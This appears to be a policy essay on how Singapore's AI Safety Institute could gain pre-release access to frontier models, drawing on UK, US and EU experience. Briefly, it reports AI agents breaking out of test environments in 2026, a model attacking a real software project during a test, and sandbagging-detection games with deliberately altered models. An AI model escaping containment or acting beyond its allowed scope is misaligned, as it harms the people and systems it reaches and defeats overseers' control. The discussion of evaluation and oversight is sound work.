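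Singapore could adapt the "auditing game" that UK AISI ran in late 2025 to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Researchers could take 30 copies of an open model and train 15 of them to hide an ability or to behave badly only in certain circumstances. One group of testers would come from Singapore's accredited firms and institute, and another from teams that specialise in frontier models. Both groups would get the same time and computing power, and neither would know which copies the researchers had altered. If both found 11 or 12 of the 15 altered copies with few false alarms, experience testing applications would be worth more than critics suppose. If Singapore's testers found only the faults that appeared in ordinary use, the government would know what training they lacked.

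Developers could supply a harder test. OpenAI and Anthropic should still have the versions of the agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026, and others from the same period that did not. Testers could examine a mixture of both in a sealed environment, without knowing which had broken out, and predict which would. A good record of predictions would be the closest equivalent to the repayment data that banks use to check their credit models.

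Before a model's release, Singapore's institute could record the languages in which it expected the most safeguard failures. The developer could then compare that list with the misuse it detected over the following six months, provided it searched equally hard in every language. If the institute's predictions proved accurate for several models in a row, developers would have a practical reason to give it early access to the next one.

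## Whether frontier developers would open their models to testers

Banks need a licence from MAS to operate in Singapore, so they answer when MAS asks how a lending model works. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their largest models mostly in other countries and don't need a Singaporean licence to sell access to them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute therefore needs the developer's agreement to examine one of those models before its release.

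Developers sometimes open their models to outside testers, who find faults that a company's own staff missed, and a respected institute's report can reassure customers. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in Singapore that when the company trains a new model "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are", according to Koh. But a company that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it, and in 2026 its own government could ask it to do so.

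### What Microsoft and Anthropic promised Singapore

IMDA signed its agreement with Microsoft on 12 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company offered it only to selected firms. Lee described the Microsoft agreement as a way to explore access to frontier models for testing. The two sides agreed to develop test methods together and to share information on good practice and governance.

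Microsoft is an odd partner for this purpose because it is not a leading frontier developer. IMDA noted that Microsoft has its own models and sells many others, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, through its cloud service. Singapore's institute could already test most of those as a paying customer, and Microsoft can't give it access to an unreleased Claude model. IMDA evidently wants earlier access, since it said that giving models to trusted partners sooner would help them strengthen their defences, but the published terms include no commitment to provide it.

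Anthropic is a frontier developer, so its agreement of 14 October matters more. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement covers testing standards and research on AI adoption, as well as the exchanges on evaluating models and responding to incidents. Anthropic also offered data on how people use Claude and help with skills.

When asked about access that day, Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, said Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models, Koh reported, though organisations there can apply to the company's cyber-verification programme like anyone else. He also promised to share information about cyber incidents as quickly as the company responsibly could, which leaves the timing to Anthropic.

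Technical exchanges could still be useful. Anthropic's engineers might show Singapore's testers how to draw out a model's full ability, for example, and the testers might show the engineers which Malay or Tamil prompts get past Claude's safeguards. The testers would know more when the model came out, but they would not be able to delay its release or warn the public about a danger before customers started using it.

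Singapore's agreements with the other two large developers focus on using AI. MDDI announced in May that OpenAI would commit more than S$300 million to the country, under a plan centred on an applied AI laboratory. The plan's stated aims were applied innovation, talent and wider access to AI for citizens and businesses. That month, MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026) announced a partnership on public problems, workforce skills, enterprise innovation and a "secure ecosystem".

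Anthropic has made similar promises to other governments in the region. In April the Australian Government (2026) published its own memorandum with the company, which records their "shared understanding and intent". Anthropic has signed another with South Korea's science ministry that includes evaluating model safety in Korean, and it has an agreement on evaluation methods with Japan's AI Safety Institute. Singapore does not seem to have gained earlier access through its longer record in testing.

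### Britain's lost weeks

Britain's AI Security Institute has got much further through voluntary cooperation. Developers have let it test many frontier models before release, and the tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. But as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and would need new legislation to get one.

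In September 2026 that goodwill ran into American policy:

- **9 September.** International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported that Anthropic had released its new model only to vetted American organisations. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of testing before a launch. Other developers were still giving it access.
- **22 September.** Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
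- **24 September.** Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them.
- **25 September.** A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.
- **11 October.** The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision.

According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models, and called this its policy for every new frontier model. But other developers were still giving the UK institute access in early September, which is hard to reconcile with that policy.

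Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the same as the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic's interruption was longer, with at least 32 days between the first news that it had withheld Mythos 5.1 and the news of the reversal. OpenAI's response is less clear. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering the models that both companies had launched on 22 September, but OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Mythos 5.1 remains the clearest case of a model that the institute did not get.

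Accounts also differ on how firm the instruction was. Politico called it a request, but Butcher wrote that the White House had ordered the companies to stop (*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). Butcher credited the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to questions when The Straits Times published Reuters' account (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

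Later events support the Telegraph's report, at least for OpenAI. On 1 December the institute published tests of OpenAI's two Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which would be very hard to do without the developer's help.

Anthropic's decision could also have been retaliation for an embarrassing result. In July the British institute caught Mythos 5 attacking a real software project during a test, and in September Anthropic withheld the next Mythos model from it. The American request is enough to explain the decision, and Anthropic has not connected the two events. Still, an institute without legal powers cannot rule out retaliation, and its staff may remember the episode when they next decide what to publish.

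The dispute means that a developer's consent may not be enough for Singapore to get access. Britain is a close intelligence ally of the United States, but its minister still had to lobby to recover access that the institute had had for years, and Singapore would be asking for new access.

### Washington's consortium and its voluntary tests

The United States has also tried a consortium. In February 2024 NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department, convened more than 200 companies, universities and civil-society groups to support its new AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta joined. The members were to help write guidance on red teaming, evaluating dangerous capabilities, managing risk and labelling AI-generated content.

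Membership did not require a developer to give testers access to its models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed separate agreements with the institute in August 2024 that allowed it to examine their major new models before and after release. That November, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The consortium's original agenda lasted about a year. President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. In March Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that dropped AI safety and fairness from their tasks and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept its direct ties to developers, and Anthropic still had a formal agreement with it when the company opened its Tokyo office.

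This history gives little reason to expect that a large membership will lead to access. The companies belonged to the same consortium as their critics, but the government tested their models under private agreements. Singapore's agenda would probably be less likely to change suddenly, because one party has governed the country since 1959.

A second voluntary scheme followed in August 2026, when the White House completed a framework for testing how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Trump had ordered it on 2 June. Stanciuc (2026) stressed in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that participation was optional for developers. Outsiders can't easily judge the tests. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for records about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined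 to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A developer that might need the US government's permission to sell abroad has a strong reason to volunteer for that government's tests. Earlier in 2026 the US barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to ‘trusted partners’* (2026) reported that in late June the government let the company give Mythos 5 to more than 100 trusted companies and institutions. In July CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases. On 9 October Trump's AI task force went further and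 said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The fullest access that outsiders have obtained in 2026 came through private contracts. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. In mid-November OpenAI described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) its agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research (a British evaluator), and Transluce and Goodfire, which study the inner workings of models.

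These evaluators can see much that a tester with an access key cannot, such as how staff discuss a worrying result or which warnings they set aside. They might also examine an agent while it is still experimental, the stage at which the 2026 break-ins happened.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners American regulators station inside large banks. A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them home, and the regulator can act on what they find. METR has no such authority. But the public may learn more from METR, because it can publish, while a bank examiner's findings are normally confidential.

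Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could release because they feared exposing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which appeared two days before Anthropic's announcement. Under the terms that followed, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access than METR and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

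Some redaction is reasonable. If an agent escaped through a flaw in a company's network, publishing the details would invite others to use it. Delaying a report is more dangerous than redacting it, because a report that appears six weeks after a model's launch can correct the record but can't help a hospital that has already connected the model to its patient files.

| Who wants access | On what basis | Access to unreleased models | Who can limit it |
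|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's government | Memorandum with Anthropic | No priority access | Anthropic, and possibly Washington |
| Britain's institute | Voluntary arrangements | Usually, with a break in autumn 2026 | The developer, and Washington in practice |
| METR at Anthropic | Agreement with the company | Employee-like | Anthropic, through narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's assessors | Agreements with the company | Within an agreed scope | OpenAI, through redactions and requests for delay |
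| The EU's AI Office | The AI Act | Can request it by law | The Act's own limits, and a developer's resistance |

The European case suggests that legal power does not guarantee access. Constantin reported that the AI Office had struggled to get access to frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, although Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice. Britain, with no legal power to demand access, had tested Mythos Preview by April. Its institute had skilled staff and tests ready to run, which made giving it access worthwhile for developers. The AI Office could not enforce its requests until August 2026, so it is too early to draw firm conclusions from the comparison.

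### The developers' own forum

Developers can also check each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes guidance on evaluating dangerous capabilities, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. It has no government members, and it doesn't license models or publish a grade for each member's safety work.

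The largest developers cooperated more closely after the incidents of 2026. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic had also neared a deal to stress-test each other's systems, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The two companies had done this once before, in 2025, on models already on the market, and published their findings.

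Rival developers are excellent testers in some respects, because they know which shortcuts a tired engineering team takes and already know how to draw out a model's abilities. But a company that exposes a serious fault in a rival's model can expect the rival to do the same to it next time, which may make both companies either careful or lenient. Competition law also limits what rivals can agree about when to release their products.

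The American nuclear operators' institute worked better because utilities had few secrets from one another and a regulator could shut their plants, advantages the Forum lacks. The Forum could still help Singapore if its members adopted a common format for sharing test results with governments, since a small institute would then not have to negotiate a separate format with each company.

### What Singapore could bargain with

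Singapore's government buys AI, so it can set conditions on the developers it buys from. If GovTech paid US$200 a month for each of its 1,500 Claude Code users, the contract would be worth US$3.6 million a year, which is very little to a company of Anthropic's size. Singapore uses Claude nearly six times as much as expected for its population, the second-highest rate among 121 countries, but that makes it only about as large a market as an average country of 35 million people. Developers would want to keep that market, but not enough to change how they release models.

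The publicity may be worth more to them than the money. Anthropic's regional manager, Dale Finlay, praised the government's years of work on testing, and said that customers in Singapore hold AI to a high standard. A company that sells itself on trust would find it awkward if the same government announced that it had refused a reasonable request. (GIC's investment in Anthropic is a poor lever, because an investor pressing for test access would deepen the conflict of interest.)

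Banks offer better leverage because the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) holds them responsible for AI they buy from others. If MAS told banks not to move a high-risk service to a new model until an independent tester had reported on it, the developer would lose sales while they waited. The developer would therefore have a reason to give testers the model early. International banks such as HSBC might apply the same condition in other countries for convenience, so the developer could lose sales there too.

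The drawback is that banks would sometimes stay on an older and less secure model while they waited. A tester that had its methods ready could keep the wait short. Britain's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra through Zero Energy, for example, would take about eight days in sequence and much less in parallel. Singapore could use the wait to run its multilingual tests of safeguards. A bank regulator can arrange for testers to have access before banks adopt a model, but not before the model is released.

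Singapore's role as a regional convener also has some value. FAR.AI, one of the AI Verify Foundation's non-profit members, opened its first office outside the United States in Singapore in August, according to FutureCIO's *FAR.AI opens first international office in Singapore* (2026), and it has already worked with IMDA. If Singapore's institute tested safeguards for all of South-East Asia, a developer could make one arrangement instead of a dozen to cover a region of almost 700 million people. But Singapore's neighbours would have to accept its results, and Anthropic's separate agreements with Japan and South Korea suggest that larger countries prefer to deal with developers themselves.

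Singapore's ties to both the United States and China are its most distinctive asset, but they could also keep it from getting access to frontier models. Its government hosted the talks on the Singapore Consensus and could credibly run the same tests on both countries' models. However, Constantin cited reporting that OpenAI and Google had sold advanced AI to Singapore-registered arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, whose parent companies are on a Pentagon list. American export controls do not cover Singapore. Anthropic refuses to sell its frontier models to Chinese-owned companies wherever they are, and has pressed Washington for wider controls. An American official deciding whether Singapore should see an unreleased model will probably think of those sales before its testing record.

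The government seems to expect limits on access. In a written answer to Parliament on 7 July, MDDI (2026) said that export controls and geopolitics would shape access to frontier models for the foreseeable future, and that Singapore would keep partnerships with several providers. It also said that advanced research and cybersecurity benefit from frontier models but make up a small share of demand. Keeping several providers is sensible for a country that wants to use AI, but it does little for one that wants to test the most dangerous models, because testing one supplier's model does not show what another's can do. Having several suppliers does at least let the government insist on conditions in a contract, since it can turn to another supplier.

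### How to tell whether goodwill is enough

A record of access would show more than agreements do about whether developers open their models to testers. For each major model, Singapore's institute could publish when it asked for access, when it received it, which version it got, whether the safeguards were off, and whether the developer changed anything in response. It could leave out trade secrets. Britain's institute took a step in this direction when its head, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it had not received Mythos 5.1.

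A percentage would be a poor summary of the record. If developers released 20 frontier models in two years and shared 19 of them with testers in advance, the remaining model might be the one best able to break into a power company. Developers and governments have most reason to restrict a model when it is unusually capable, as the Mythos case suggests, so the models they refuse to share are likely to be the ones that most need testing.

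A year without refusals would also be weak evidence that developers reliably grant access. If developers refused one request in 20 at random, an institute that made ten requests would have a 60 per cent chance of seeing no refusal.

Supporters of voluntary access should look for cases in which an institute finds a serious danger shortly before a launch, the developer postpones the launch to deal with it, and the same institute receives the next model on time. Several such cases at different companies would be good evidence that developers keep cooperating after testers find problems. If developers launched anyway, or gave the institute less access afterwards, the critics would have the stronger argument.

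The fairest comparison would be between Britain and the EU. Both will want to examine many of the same models in 2027, Britain by agreement with developers and the EU with the power to fine them. Officials could compare how early each gets a model, how complete the version is, and how often the US government interferes. If the EU's AI Office regularly obtained models that developers had kept from Britain, the case for a legal right of access would be strong. If Britain continued to get more access, Singapore would do better to spend its money on skilled testers than on a law that few developers would feel bound by.

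Sellitto said in October 2026 that Singapore had no priority access, which gives a baseline for measuring progress. IMDA and MDDI could set themselves a date, perhaps the end of 2027, by which at least two frontier developers should have let the institute test a model before release. If fewer than two had done so by then, MAS could consult on requiring independent tests before banks put new models to high-risk uses.
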